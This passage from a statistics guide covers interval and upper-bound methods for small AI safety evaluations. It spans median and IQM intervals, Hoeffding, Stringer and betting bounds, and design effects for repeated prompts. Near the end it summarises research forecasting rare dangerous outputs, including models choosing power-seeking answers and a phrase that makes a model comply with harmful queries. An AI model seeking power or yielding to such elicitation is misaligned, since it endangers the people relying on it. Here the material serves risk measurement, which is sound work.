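With j = 1, the interval is the whole range of the sample. It misses only if all n scores fall on the same side of the median, so its coverage is

1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ

This is 93.75% for five items and 96.9% for six. A 95% interval between two observed scores therefore needs at least six items. Larger samples allow narrower choices:

| Items | Scores at the two ends | Coverage | Coverage one rank further in |
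|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1st and 6th | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| 10 | 2nd and 9th | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 6th and 15th | 95.9% | 88.5% |
| 40 | 14th and 27th | 96.2% | 91.9% |

Coverage moves in steps because the ends must be whole ranks, so it usually exceeds 95%.

The interval can be less robust than the median. In the earlier example of five tasks that took 2, 4, 5, 9 and 60 minutes, the interval from 2 to 60 has 93.75% coverage. If the longest task had taken 600 minutes, the median would still be 5, but the interval would end at 600. With 20 items, the five highest scores could increase by any amount without moving the upper end.

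The argument does not require every score to come from the same distribution. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (2024) constructs an interval with guaranteed coverage at every sample size, assuming only that the scores' distributions have the same median. The interval's endpoints are ordered scores, as they are here, when the sample size is above a minimum that depends on the nominal level.

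Ties can only raise the coverage. In the severity test, the 14th and 27th scores are both 0, so the interval is the single point 0. Unlike most zero-width intervals for a harm rate, this interval for the median is almost certainly correct, because a median of 0 requires only that at least half of all prompts draw a harmless response. André and colleagues warn that such point intervals can show 100% coverage in a simulation without showing what other samples might have contained.

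### Quartiles and the IQR

The same argument works for the 75th percentile, except that each score falls below it with probability ¾. All n scores lie below it with probability 0.75ⁿ and above it with probability 0.25ⁿ. The sample range therefore reaches 95% coverage with 11 items, but when it misses the percentile, it nearly always lies entirely below it. Limiting misses on each side to 2.5% takes at least 13 items, since 0.75¹² is 3.2% and 0.75¹³ is 2.4%.

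With 40 items, the interval runs from the 24th score to the 36th. In the severity test both scores are 0, but the 36th is the last zero, so one more harmful response would have moved the upper limit to 1.

An interval for the IQR is harder to get because both quartiles are uncertain. An interval with guaranteed coverage combines a lower and an upper limit for each quartile. To keep the total failure rate within 5%, each of the four limits can fail at most 1.25% of the time, which requires at least 16 items.

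Even with 16 items, the interval for the IQR is useless because it runs from 0 to the full range of the sample. The lower end is 0 because the 25th percentile could be as high as the 9th score and the 75th as low as the 8th. It can rise above 0 only with at least 22 items. Other methods give narrower intervals but do not guarantee their coverage.

### Percentile intervals for a median

The percentile bootstrap does nearly the same thing as the exact method. If n is odd, the median of every resample is one of the original scores, so resampling amounts to choosing a rank at random. In a sample of ten, the lowest score can be the median of a resample only if it is drawn at least five times. *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) uses this equivalence to draw the rank without generating resamples.

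For odd n, the binomial formula also gives the ranks at which a percentile interval ends. With 25 continuous scores, the percentile interval runs from the 8th to the 18th score, the same as the exact interval, and has 95.7% coverage. With 21 scores, the percentile interval runs from the 7th to the 15th and has 92.2% coverage, while the exact interval runs from the 6th to the 16th and has 97.3%. These figures hold for any continuous distribution, however skewed.

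André and colleagues found similar results in simulations that drew samples from curves fitted to real medical-imaging scores. Percentile intervals for medians had adequate coverage for every type of segmentation score. Coverage for means improved much more slowly for the most skewed types of score than for the others, but there was no consistent difference of this kind for medians, trimmed means or IQRs.

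Outliers also had less effect. For the model-task pairs where percentile intervals for the mean did worst, the same method gave good coverage for the median and the trimmed mean. However, switching to the median does not fix the interval for the mean. Evaluators who switch after seeing outliers are estimating a different quantity, one that is easier to estimate.

Measures of spread needed more data than measures of centre. André and colleagues compared the coverage of intervals for medians and IQRs across nine types of score. Coverage was significantly better for the median on all nine at 10 and 25 scans, but not consistently better in larger samples.

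### Why BCa fails for medians

BCa does well for means but very badly for medians. In the same simulations, its coverage for the median fell as the number of scans grew, whereas a sound method's coverage should approach 95%. The failure was worst for scores that measure distances between outlines, and it also appeared for the IQR of one of those scores.

The cause is the acceleration, which BCa calculates by leaving out one score at a time. For a mean, each omission changes the result by a different amount, and BCa estimates the skewness from these changes. For a median, many omissions give the same result. With the five task times above, leaving out 2 or 4 gives a median of 7, leaving out 5 gives 6.5, and leaving out 9 or 60 gives 4.5. None of these medians would change if the longest task had taken 600 minutes.

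Leaving out one score at a time gives at most three distinct medians when the number of scores is odd, and at most two when it is even. In the even case, half of the omissions give one of the two middle scores and half give the other. If those two scores differ, the cubed deviations cancel and the acceleration is exactly 0, however skewed the data are. If they are equal, every deviation is 0 and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

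André and colleagues add that nearly equal middle scores make the calculation numerically unstable. This may explain why coverage falls in larger samples, where neighbouring scores near the median lie closer together. With whole-number grades, a tie at the median becomes almost certain as the sample grows.

Evaluators can easily end up using BCa for medians. *Spark-LLM-Eval* describes BCa as having better coverage than the percentile bootstrap, especially for skewed distributions, which is reasonable for means but wrong for medians. BCa is also SciPy's default, so an evaluator who replaces the mean with the median and keeps the other settings will use it. The percentile bootstrap is a safe replacement, and the exact interval is better still for small samples. The basic bootstrap is not a good alternative because it also did badly for medians and IQRs.

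### An interval for the MAD

The MAD is the median of the distances from the sample median. The exact method for medians would apply if those distances were measured from a known population median, but estimating that median from the same scores adds error that the method ignores. Arachchige and Prendergast found that nominal 95% intervals built this way could have less than 80% coverage.

Their own interval includes the extra error:

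MAD ± 1.96 × √(V/n)

V = [1/(4B₁²)] × [1 + B₂/f(M)²]

Here M is the population median, f is the density of the scores (how thickly they are spread at a given value) and F is the cumulative distribution. The other terms are

B₁ = f(M − MAD) + f(M + MAD)

B₃ = f(M − MAD) − f(M + MAD)

B₂ = B₃² + 4 × B₃ × f(M) × [1 − F(M + MAD) − F(M − MAD)]

The factor 1/(4B₁²) would be the variance if the median were known. It is large when few scores lie near the two points one MAD from the median, because the sample then contains little information about where those points are. The second bracket adds the variance from estimating the median. For symmetrical scores, B₃ and B₂ are 0, so estimating the median adds no variance in large samples.

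When scores are skewed, ignoring the second bracket makes the interval substantially too narrow. For exponential scores with a mean of 1, the first factor is 0.20 and V is 0.49, so the interval is only 64% as wide as it should be. Its coverage approaches 79%, which is consistent with the failure that Arachchige and Prendergast observed.

Evaluators do not know f or F, so Arachchige and Prendergast estimate them by fitting a flexible curve with four parameters, two of which control its shape. They then measured coverage on four skewed distributions, with 10,000 samples for each setting:

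| Items | Lognormal | Exponential | Chi-square, 5 degrees of freedom | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.8% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 94.4% | 94.7% |

This is good coverage for such skewed data. Student's t interval for the mean would have noticeably worse coverage with 50 lognormal scores. But the smallest sample had 50 scores, so these results do not support using the tested interval with 20 or 30 items.

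Some intervals were also extremely wide at 50 items. The average width for exponential scores was 1.93, four times the MAD, while the formula with the true density gives 0.39. A few very wide intervals, presumably from poorly fitting curves, must account for the difference. At 100 items, the average width was 0.29.

#### Tied scores

The formula assumes that the distribution is smooth around M, M − MAD and M + MAD. Severity grades violate this assumption. In the severity test, all three points are 0, where 90% of the scores lie, so the distribution has no density there. Software that fits a smooth curve may still print an interval, but the interval's width depends on the curve chosen.

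Bootstrapping the MAD doesn't require estimating a density, but tied scores are still a problem. A resample from the severity test has a MAD of 0 whenever more than half of its 40 scores are 0. Fewer than one resample in a billion fails to meet this condition, so the percentile interval is the single point 0.

When the share of zeros is closer to half, changing one score can change the interval sharply. Suppose 25 of 40 responses score 0 and the other 15 score 4. A resample has a MAD of 2 if it contains exactly 20 of each score, and a MAD of 0 otherwise. About 3.4% of resamples have a MAD of 2. This is more than 2.5%, so the 97.5th percentile is 2 and the interval runs from 0 to 2. If one of the 15 responses had scored 0 instead of 4, only 1.9% of resamples would have a MAD of 2, and both ends of the interval would be 0.

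The IQR has the same problem at a different threshold. In the earlier example of a model that is harmless on 75% of prompts, the IQR of a 40-prompt test was about as likely to be 0 as 4. If a test has 30 scores of 0 and 10 scores of 4, the IQRs of its resamples vary in the same way, so the percentile interval runs from 0 to 4, the full range possible for the IQR with these scores.

### Trimmed means and the interquartile mean

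A trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median in how much of the data it uses. Its standard interval, which John Tukey and Donald McLaughlin proposed in 1963, is

trimmed mean ± t × s_w / [(1 − 2g)√n]

where g is the share trimmed from each end. To get s_w, replace each trimmed score with the nearest score that remains, and calculate the standard deviation of all n values. The multiple t comes from Student's distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of scores kept.

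Trimming one score from each end of the five task times leaves 4, 5 and 9, with a mean of 6 minutes. Computing s_w from 4, 4, 5, 9 and 9 gives a 95% interval of 6 ± 8.3 minutes, much narrower than the t interval for the ordinary mean, 16 ± 31. The narrower interval still includes negative times, and it estimates the trimmed mean rather than the ordinary mean. For the severity test, s_w is 0 at 10% or 25% trimming, so the interval is again the single point 0.

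#### Origins in reinforcement learning

The 25% trimmed mean is called the *interquartile mean*, or IQM. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended it for comparing algorithms that learn by trial and error, often on video games. Researchers usually trained each algorithm only three to ten times per game, because training is expensive. They summarised the scores across games by a mean, which one game could dominate, or a median, which stays the same even if nearly half the games score 0.

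The IQM pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues computed its interval with a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each game so that every resample includes every game. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 games. They then trained one of the algorithms another 100 times and checked the interval's coverage by drawing 10,000 smaller sets of runs from those 200.

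Percentile intervals for both the IQM and the median had good coverage with about ten or more runs per game, but under-covered with three. The IQM's intervals were much narrower than the median's. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

Ten runs on 26 games give 260 scores, so this result does not show that ten prompts are enough for an IQM. The resampling also keeps the games fixed, so the interval reflects variation between training runs but not the choice of games. In most language-model evaluations, the choice of prompts is the main source of uncertainty.

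Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, says that Agarwal and colleagues' software library suits large benchmarks rather than small custom tests. Based on simulations, Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's own software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

#### Use with language models

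Work on language models has since adopted the IQM. *TRACER* (2026), which studies how AI agents retain the output of their tools, reports IQMs of token use with intervals from 10,000 resamples stratified by task difficulty. If the user supplies no strata, its code treats all observations as one group. Giving each observation its own stratum would make every resample identical and reduce the interval to a single point.

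*KernelGenBench* (2026) tests how well models write efficient code for specialised processors. It defines the IQM and the median but uses the geometric mean in its main tables, which makes sense because its scores are speed ratios.

Trimming can hide important failures. In *SUN* (2026), a study of agents that seek out unfamiliar situations, one version of the method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median. It had collapsed in some training runs on the two hardest mazes, and the IQM discarded those runs. The median can be more sensitive to such failures because Agarwal and colleagues average each game's scores across runs, then take the median of those averages, which failed runs pull down.

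*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of language models' forecasts, reports the mean, the 10% trimmed mean, the median and the share of series with an error ratio of at least 10. In one set of forecasts by a model with 70 billion parameters, the median showed almost no effect although a substantial share of series had ratios that high, so reporting only the median would have hidden the problem. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the median ratio was 33.9 and 63% of series had ratios of at least 10.

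*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) does the opposite of trimming by averaging only the worst one, three or five sub-task scores, so that the overall mean does not hide severe failures. The same averages over individual responses in the severity test would be 10, 5 and 3.2. They show how bad the observed failures were, but they tend to rise as evaluators add items, so they are not comparable between tests of different sizes.

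Choosing a summary after seeing the scores is also risky. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) warns that switching to a median or trimmed mean can obscure a method's failures, and that the results may influence how much researchers trim. Evaluators should set the trimming share before grading, and report the ordinary mean and the number of severe responses beside the trimmed result.

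## Allowing for harms the sample has not shown

Trimming discards observed severe responses, but even the ordinary mean leaves out kinds of response that have not yet appeared. Suppose one prompt in 100 draws a response graded 10. That outcome adds 0.1 to the true mean severity, yet a test of 40 prompts misses it with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. A missed outcome has no effect on the resamples, the standard deviation or the skewness estimate. To allow for it, evaluators need information from outside the sample, such as a limit on severity or an assumption about how the tail continues.

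### Why no interval works for every distribution

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that better formulas cannot remove this problem. Their theorem, as Owen summarises it, applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

1. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
2. Every number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
3. Mixing two distributions from the class gives another member of the class.

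Suppose a method's intervals contain the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in such a class. Then, by the theorem, they also contain any other given number at least 95% of the time, so they are useless for locating the mean.

The proof uses rare, enormous scores. Replacing one item in a million with an item that scores 99.6 million raises a population's mean from 0.40 to 100. A sample of 40 includes a replaced item only 0.004% of the time, so the original and new populations almost always produce the same samples. The method must include 100 in at least 95% of its intervals for the new population, so it must also include 100 in nearly 95% of its intervals for the original. The same argument works for any number in place of 100, if the extra score is rare enough and large enough.

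Larger samples do not help, because the extra score can be rarer still. Testing until the results look clear does not help either, since the theorem covers sample sizes that depend on the data. Assuming a finite variance is also not enough, because the distributions with finite variance meet all three conditions. The distributions that have some maximum meet them too, so evaluators have to know the value of the maximum, not just that one exists.

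Upper limits on average harm are harder to guarantee than lower limits. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives guaranteed lower limits for the means of counts that cannot be negative but have no maximum. An evaluator can therefore show that a model does at least a certain amount of harm on average without assuming a limit on the worst case, but a developer who wants to show that it does at most a certain amount has to assume one.

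The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the tail looks like, but it does not imply that Student's t or the bootstrap t always does badly. The bootstrap also has a more specific failure. Krishna Athreya showed in 1987 that when the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the bootstrap distribution of the mean does not approach the correct distribution as the number of items grows. Even in huge samples, the largest score accounts for a sizeable part of the squared deviations, as the response graded 10 does in the severity test. The distribution of resample means therefore continues to depend on how often each resample includes that score.

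### What a known maximum adds

Severity grades have a maximum of 10, so the mean of any population of grades is at most 10 and the theorem's second condition fails. An outcome that affects a share π of prompts can add at most 10π to the mean.

This makes a guaranteed upper limit possible, but the limit cannot be very low. Suppose all 40 responses are harmless. If 8.8% of prompts drew a 10 and the rest drew 0, the mean severity would be 0.88, and the probability of 40 harmless responses in a row would be 2.5%. A method whose upper limit falls below the true mean at most 2.5% of the time must therefore give a limit of at least 0.88 for this sample. Student's t and the bootstrap intervals give 0. Lowering that minimum to 0.1 would take 368 responses, all harmless.

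The maximum has to come from the scale, not from the highest observed grade. Assuming too high a maximum loosens the limit but leaves it valid, while assuming too low a maximum removes the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to the mean grade, not to damage in the world. If graders give a 10 both to a response that could wipe out one person's savings and to one that could kill thousands of people, a limit on the mean grade does not limit the expected damage.

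### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds

The best-known guaranteed limit comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If independent scores lie between a and b, the probability that the sample mean falls short of the true mean μ by t or more satisfies

P(μ − x̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted error rate α and solving for t gives the upper limit

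x̄ + (b − a) × √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

With α = 2.5%, the severity test's limit is 0.40 + 10 × 0.215, or 2.55, compared with 0.93 from Student's t.

The added 2.15 would be the same for any 40 grades on this scale, because the formula takes no account of how much the scores vary. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil's *empirical Bernstein bound*, from 2009, uses the sample variance s²:

x̄ + √(2s² × ln(2/α)/n) + 7(b − a) × ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

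For the severity test, the three terms are 0.40, 0.78 and 2.62, so the limit is 3.80. The last term allows for the possibility that the sample understates the true variance, and with 40 items it cancels out the benefit of using the variance. It shrinks like 1/n, while Hoeffding's added term shrinks like 1/√n. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the empirical Bernstein limit would fall below Hoeffding's at about 140 items. At 1,000 items it would be 0.66, compared with 0.83 from Hoeffding and 0.50 from Student's t.

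Both bounds depend heavily on the assumed range. In the earlier example of 20 tasks, the mean saving was 57.5 minutes. If evaluators assume that no task can save more than 40 hours, Hoeffding's upper limit is 786 minutes per task, which is more than 13 times the sample mean.

### Counting responses above a cut-off

A simpler bound uses only the number of harmful responses. No grade exceeds 10, so the mean severity is at most 10 times the share of responses graded above 0. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 4 in 40 is 23.7%, which gives a mean of at most 2.37. This bound has the same guarantee as Hoeffding's and is slightly lower, although it treats the responses graded 1, 2 and 3 as 10s.

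A second cut-off recovers some of that information. A response graded 1 to 3 contributes at most 3 to the total, and a response graded 4 or more contributes at most 10, so

mean ≤ 3 × P(grade ≥ 1) + 7 × P(grade ≥ 4)

Evaluators need an upper limit for each probability, and giving each limit an error rate of 1.25% keeps the total at 2.5%. The limits are 25.7% for four responses in 40 and 14.9% for one in 40, which gives a mean of at most 1.82. The guarantee holds only if evaluators choose the cut-offs before grading.

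Election auditors use a similar method. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an audit that measured each batch of ballots by its *taint*, the error found in the batch divided by the largest error possible in it. The auditors sorted the batches into categories using a taint threshold fixed in advance, then calculated a *trinomial bound* from the number in each category. This bound is efficient when many batches have no error, some have small taints and very few have large ones, as is also the pattern in most severity grades.

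### The Stringer bound

Financial auditors have worked on this problem for decades. They check a sample of entries in a company's accounts, find that most are correct, and have to put an upper bound on the total overstatement. *Statistical Models and Analysis in Auditing* (1989), a report by a panel of the US National Research Council, surveys the methods for such data, which it calls nonstandard mixtures. One of the most widely used is the bound that Kenneth Stringer published in 1963.

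For severity grades, an auditor's taint corresponds to the grade divided by 10. Let pₖ be the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for k harmful responses, and let z₁, z₂ and so on be the nonzero taints from largest to smallest. The *Stringer bound* is

maximum × [p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × z₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × z₂ + …]

The first term, p₀, allows for harmful responses that the sample missed, with each counted as a 10. Each observed harmful response adds the increase from one limit to the next, scaled by its severity. With 40 prompts, the limits p₀ to p₄ are 8.8%, 13.2%, 16.9%, 20.4% and 23.7%. The taints are 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the upper limit for the severity test is 1.53.

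That is close to BCa's 1.45, but if the response graded 10 had been harmless, BCa's limit would have been 0.45 and Stringer's 1.12. With 40 harmless responses, Stringer gives 0.88, the lowest value that any guaranteed method could give.

Phan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the Stringer bound performs well in practice, but nobody had yet proved that it has its nominal coverage at ordinary confidence levels. Gyula Pap and Martien van Zuijlen had shown in 1995 that it can fail when the permitted error rate is above 50%, which no auditor would choose. Its coverage is proven when every harmful response must be a 10, because all the taints are then 1 and the formula reduces to the Clopper-Pearson limit.

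Auditors also have an advantage over evaluators because they know the reported value of every transaction before they check any. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) estimates the misstated share of a company's total reported value. An auditor who wanted complete certainty could check the transactions from largest to smallest and stop once the unchecked ones made up a smaller share of that total than the permitted error. An evaluator reviewing logged conversations has no such figure for each one, because a short, ordinary-looking conversation can contain the worst response.

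### Betting against each candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive guaranteed intervals from an imaginary game. Rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1, and choose a candidate value m for the true mean. A gambler who believes that the true mean is lower than m starts with a capital of 1. After each score X, the gambler's capital changes by the factor

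1 − λ × (X − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler sets before seeing the score. If m is the true mean, this factor is 1 on average, so no betting strategy has an expected profit. A result called *Ville's inequality* then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 40 to one in 40, or 2.5%. If the capital does reach 40, the evaluators reject m. Their upper limit is the value above which they reject every candidate.

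With λ = 1, a harmless response multiplies the capital by 1 + m and a response graded 10 multiplies it by m. For the severity test, the limit solves

(1 + m)³⁶ × (0.9 + m) × (0.8 + m) × (0.7 + m) × m = 40

The solution is 0.168, or 1.68 on the original scale. At that value, the 36 harmless responses multiply the capital by about 268, and the single response scored 10 then removes 83% of it.

A larger bet gains more from each harmless response but loses more when a severe one appears. With λ = 0.5, the limit would be 2.42. Evaluators cannot try several values of λ and keep the best result, but they can let each bet depend on earlier scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set each bet from a running estimate of the variance and cap it at half or three quarters of the largest bet allowed. With the three-quarters cap, the severity test's limit is about 1.7.

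The recommended interval also keeps the lowest upper limit reached at any point during the test. This is valid because Ville's inequality covers the whole game, but it makes the order of the items matter. If the response graded 10 had come last, the limit would have been about 1.3, so evaluators should fix a random order before grading. Ville's inequality also lets evaluators add prompts one at a time and stop whenever the answer is clear enough, without losing the guarantee, if they use a version of the method designed for continuous monitoring.

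In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, betting intervals were about as wide as the alternatives for fair coin flips but much narrower for skewed scores with low variance. Intervals from closed-form bounds stay wider than the standard interval even in very large samples. As the sample grows, a 95% interval from Maurer and Pontil's formula approaches 2.96 standard errors each way, and an improved version by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas approaches 2.72, compared with 1.96 for the standard interval.

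### A bound for small samples

Phan and colleagues' bound is easiest to understand through an earlier one that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. Gaffke's method adds one imaginary response graded 10 to the sample, then gives the 41 scores random weights that add up to 1, as the Bayesian bootstrap does. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of the weighted means, about 1.5 for the severity test. Gaffke's bound is very tight, but in 2021 it too lacked a proof.

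Phan and colleagues make the calculation more cautious so that they can prove its coverage. They first choose a rule for ranking samples from better to worse. Then, for each set of random weights, they find the highest weighted mean among all possible samples that rank no worse than the observed one. The 97.5th percentile of these means has guaranteed coverage at every sample size.

The limit depends on the rule used to rank samples. If scores can only be 0 or 1, ranking samples by their mean gives the Clopper-Pearson limit. Another option is to rank samples by Theodore Anderson's 1969 bound, which is 2.50 for the severity test. The resulting limit is never higher than Anderson's or Hoeffding's, and for 40 harmless responses it equals the minimum of 0.88.

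Phan and colleagues compared average upper limits for scores between 0 and 1 from three distributions, with 10,000 samples at each size. Their bound was lower than Hoeffding's and Maurer and Pontil's for all three. It improved on Anderson's most clearly when the long tail was on the right, as it is for severity grades. Student's t limits had a nominal error rate of 5%, but they were too low more often than that in small samples from two of the distributions. Phan and colleagues' bound takes only a few seconds to compute for 50 items.

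The table gives upper limits on mean severity at a nominal error rate of 2.5%, for the severity test and two milder results.

| Method | Severity test | Without the 10 | 40 harmless responses | Guaranteed on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0 | no |
| Stringer | 1.53 | 1.12 | 0.88 | unproved |
| Betting, λ = 1 | 1.68 | 1.13 | 0.97 | yes |
| Two cut-offs | 1.82 | 1.40 | 1.04 | yes |
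| One cut-off | 2.37 | 2.04 | 0.88 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 2.55 | 2.30 | 2.15 | yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.80 | 3.04 | 2.62 | yes |

In the population modelled on the severity test, the true mean is 0.40, and the interval from every method in the table except Student's t contains it in every possible sample. Those limits are far more conservative than that population requires, but they also have to hold for populations in which 5% or 8% of prompts lead to a grade of 10. For a safety claim based on a few dozen grades, the fixed bet and the two cut-offs are the most useful of these methods because both come with a proof and an outsider can check either in a few lines of arithmetic.

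### Models of frequency and severity

Evaluators who find these limits too high can replace the worst case with a model. Insurers commonly split an expected loss into two parts:

mean harm = rate of harmful responses × average severity of a harmful response

A Bayesian version puts a prior on each part. In the severity test without the 10, the three harmful responses are graded 1, 2 and 3, and the sample mean is 0.15. With the Jeffreys prior, the expected rate of harmful responses is 3.5/41, or 8.5%. The prior on severity can be a *Dirichlet prior*, which extends the beta prior to more than two categories and acts like adding imaginary harmful responses to the data. If it adds one such response, spread evenly over grades 1 to 10, the average severity is 11.5/4, or 2.9, and the expected mean harm is 0.25. If it adds ten, one at each grade, the average severity is 4.7 and the expected mean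 harm is 0.40.

The prior therefore allows for severe responses that the sample missed, but it also largely determines the answer, because three harmful responses give very little information about severity. Grades from earlier tests of similar models would be a better basis for the prior than an even spread. A prior based on those grades fails if the new model causes a kind of harm that its predecessors did not, as a more capable model might.

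Harm measured in money or time has no top grade, so the model also needs a formula for the tail. A common choice is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. Losses above any threshold average a/(a − 1) times that threshold. The multiple is 2 when a is 2 and 11 when a is 1.1, and the average is infinite when a is 1 or less. When a is estimated from k harmful outcomes, its standard error is about a/√k. With four outcomes and an estimate of 2, the standard error is 1, so the data cannot exclude an infinite mean. The Pareto assumption gives a useful limit only if other evidence narrows the range of a.

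### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Evaluators can also collect more information about each query. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a query once in 10,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly look safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a small set of queries and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

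The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* family and proceed as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
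3. Fit a straight line, ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, so the forecast is 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

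To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries, and the chance of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000 queries, which they simulated by drawing repeatedly from the generated queries. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. In another set of tests, they gave a model 100,000 system prompts and measured how often it chose misaligned answers, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas their method fits a line to the highest ten.

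The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
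| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better than the normal fit, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors are in probabilities so small that a large factor makes little practical difference. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

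A smaller test that came closer to real misuse sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when every query is fairly safe. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance that at least one will is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data, so a developer should not look only at the riskiest query.

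These forecasts are not confidence limits. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges to future work, and a line fitted to ten points can change considerably with a different evaluation set. The method forecasts only how often a behaviour occurs, so estimating mean harm would also require a model of severity. The tests went no further than 500,000 queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. The evaluation queries also always came from the same source as the later ones, but real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

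The straight line also assumes that the riskiest queries in deployment succeed for the same reasons as the riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply 90% of the time, while similar queries without the phrase never succeed. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of not including the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect its effect.

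## Clustered items, repeated attempts and METR's time horizons

Good prompts are harder to produce than responses, so evaluators often run each prompt many times. Suppose a test has 20 prompts and samples 50 responses to each. Twenty of the 1,000 responses are harmful, and all 20 come from one prompt, which draws a harmful response 40% of the time. The overall observed rate is 2%, as in the refusal test.

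If the 1,000 responses were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 1.3% to 3.1%. But a second team would write its own 20 prompts, and its result would depend mostly on how many of them were vulnerable. If one prompt in 20 is vulnerable in the population, 36% of sets of 20 prompts include none and 26% include two or more. A test with no vulnerable prompt would produce 1,000 harmless responses. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% if n is the number of responses, far below the true rate of 2%, and 15% if n is the number of prompts.

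### Design effect and effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the scores within a group are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

Here each prompt is a group. ρ would be 0 if every prompt had the same chance of drawing a harmful response, and 1 if each prompt gave the same result on every attempt.

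Correlation matters because each response shares its prompt with B − 1 others, where B is the number of responses per prompt. Adding those correlations to the variance of the mean multiplies it by the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample whole neighbourhoods:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. In the example, comparing the variance between and within prompts gives an estimated ρ of 0.39. The design effect is 1 + 0.39 × 49, or about 20, so the 1,000 responses give about the same precision as 50 independent prompts, the size of the refusal test.

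| ρ | Design effect, 50 responses per prompt | Effective sample size | Limit with unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 200 |
| 0.39 | 20 | 50 | 52 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The last column is the number of prompts divided by ρ. The effective sample size can't exceed this value however many responses are sampled per prompt, so after 50 responses per prompt in this test, only new prompts would increase it substantially.

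The effective sample size can replace n in the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula. In the study of text classifiers described earlier, Anglin also multiplies it by (1.96/t)², where t has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. This accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the variation between groups from only a few of them. With 20 prompts, it lowers the effective sample size from 50 to 44, and the Wilson interval becomes 0.3% to 11.4%.

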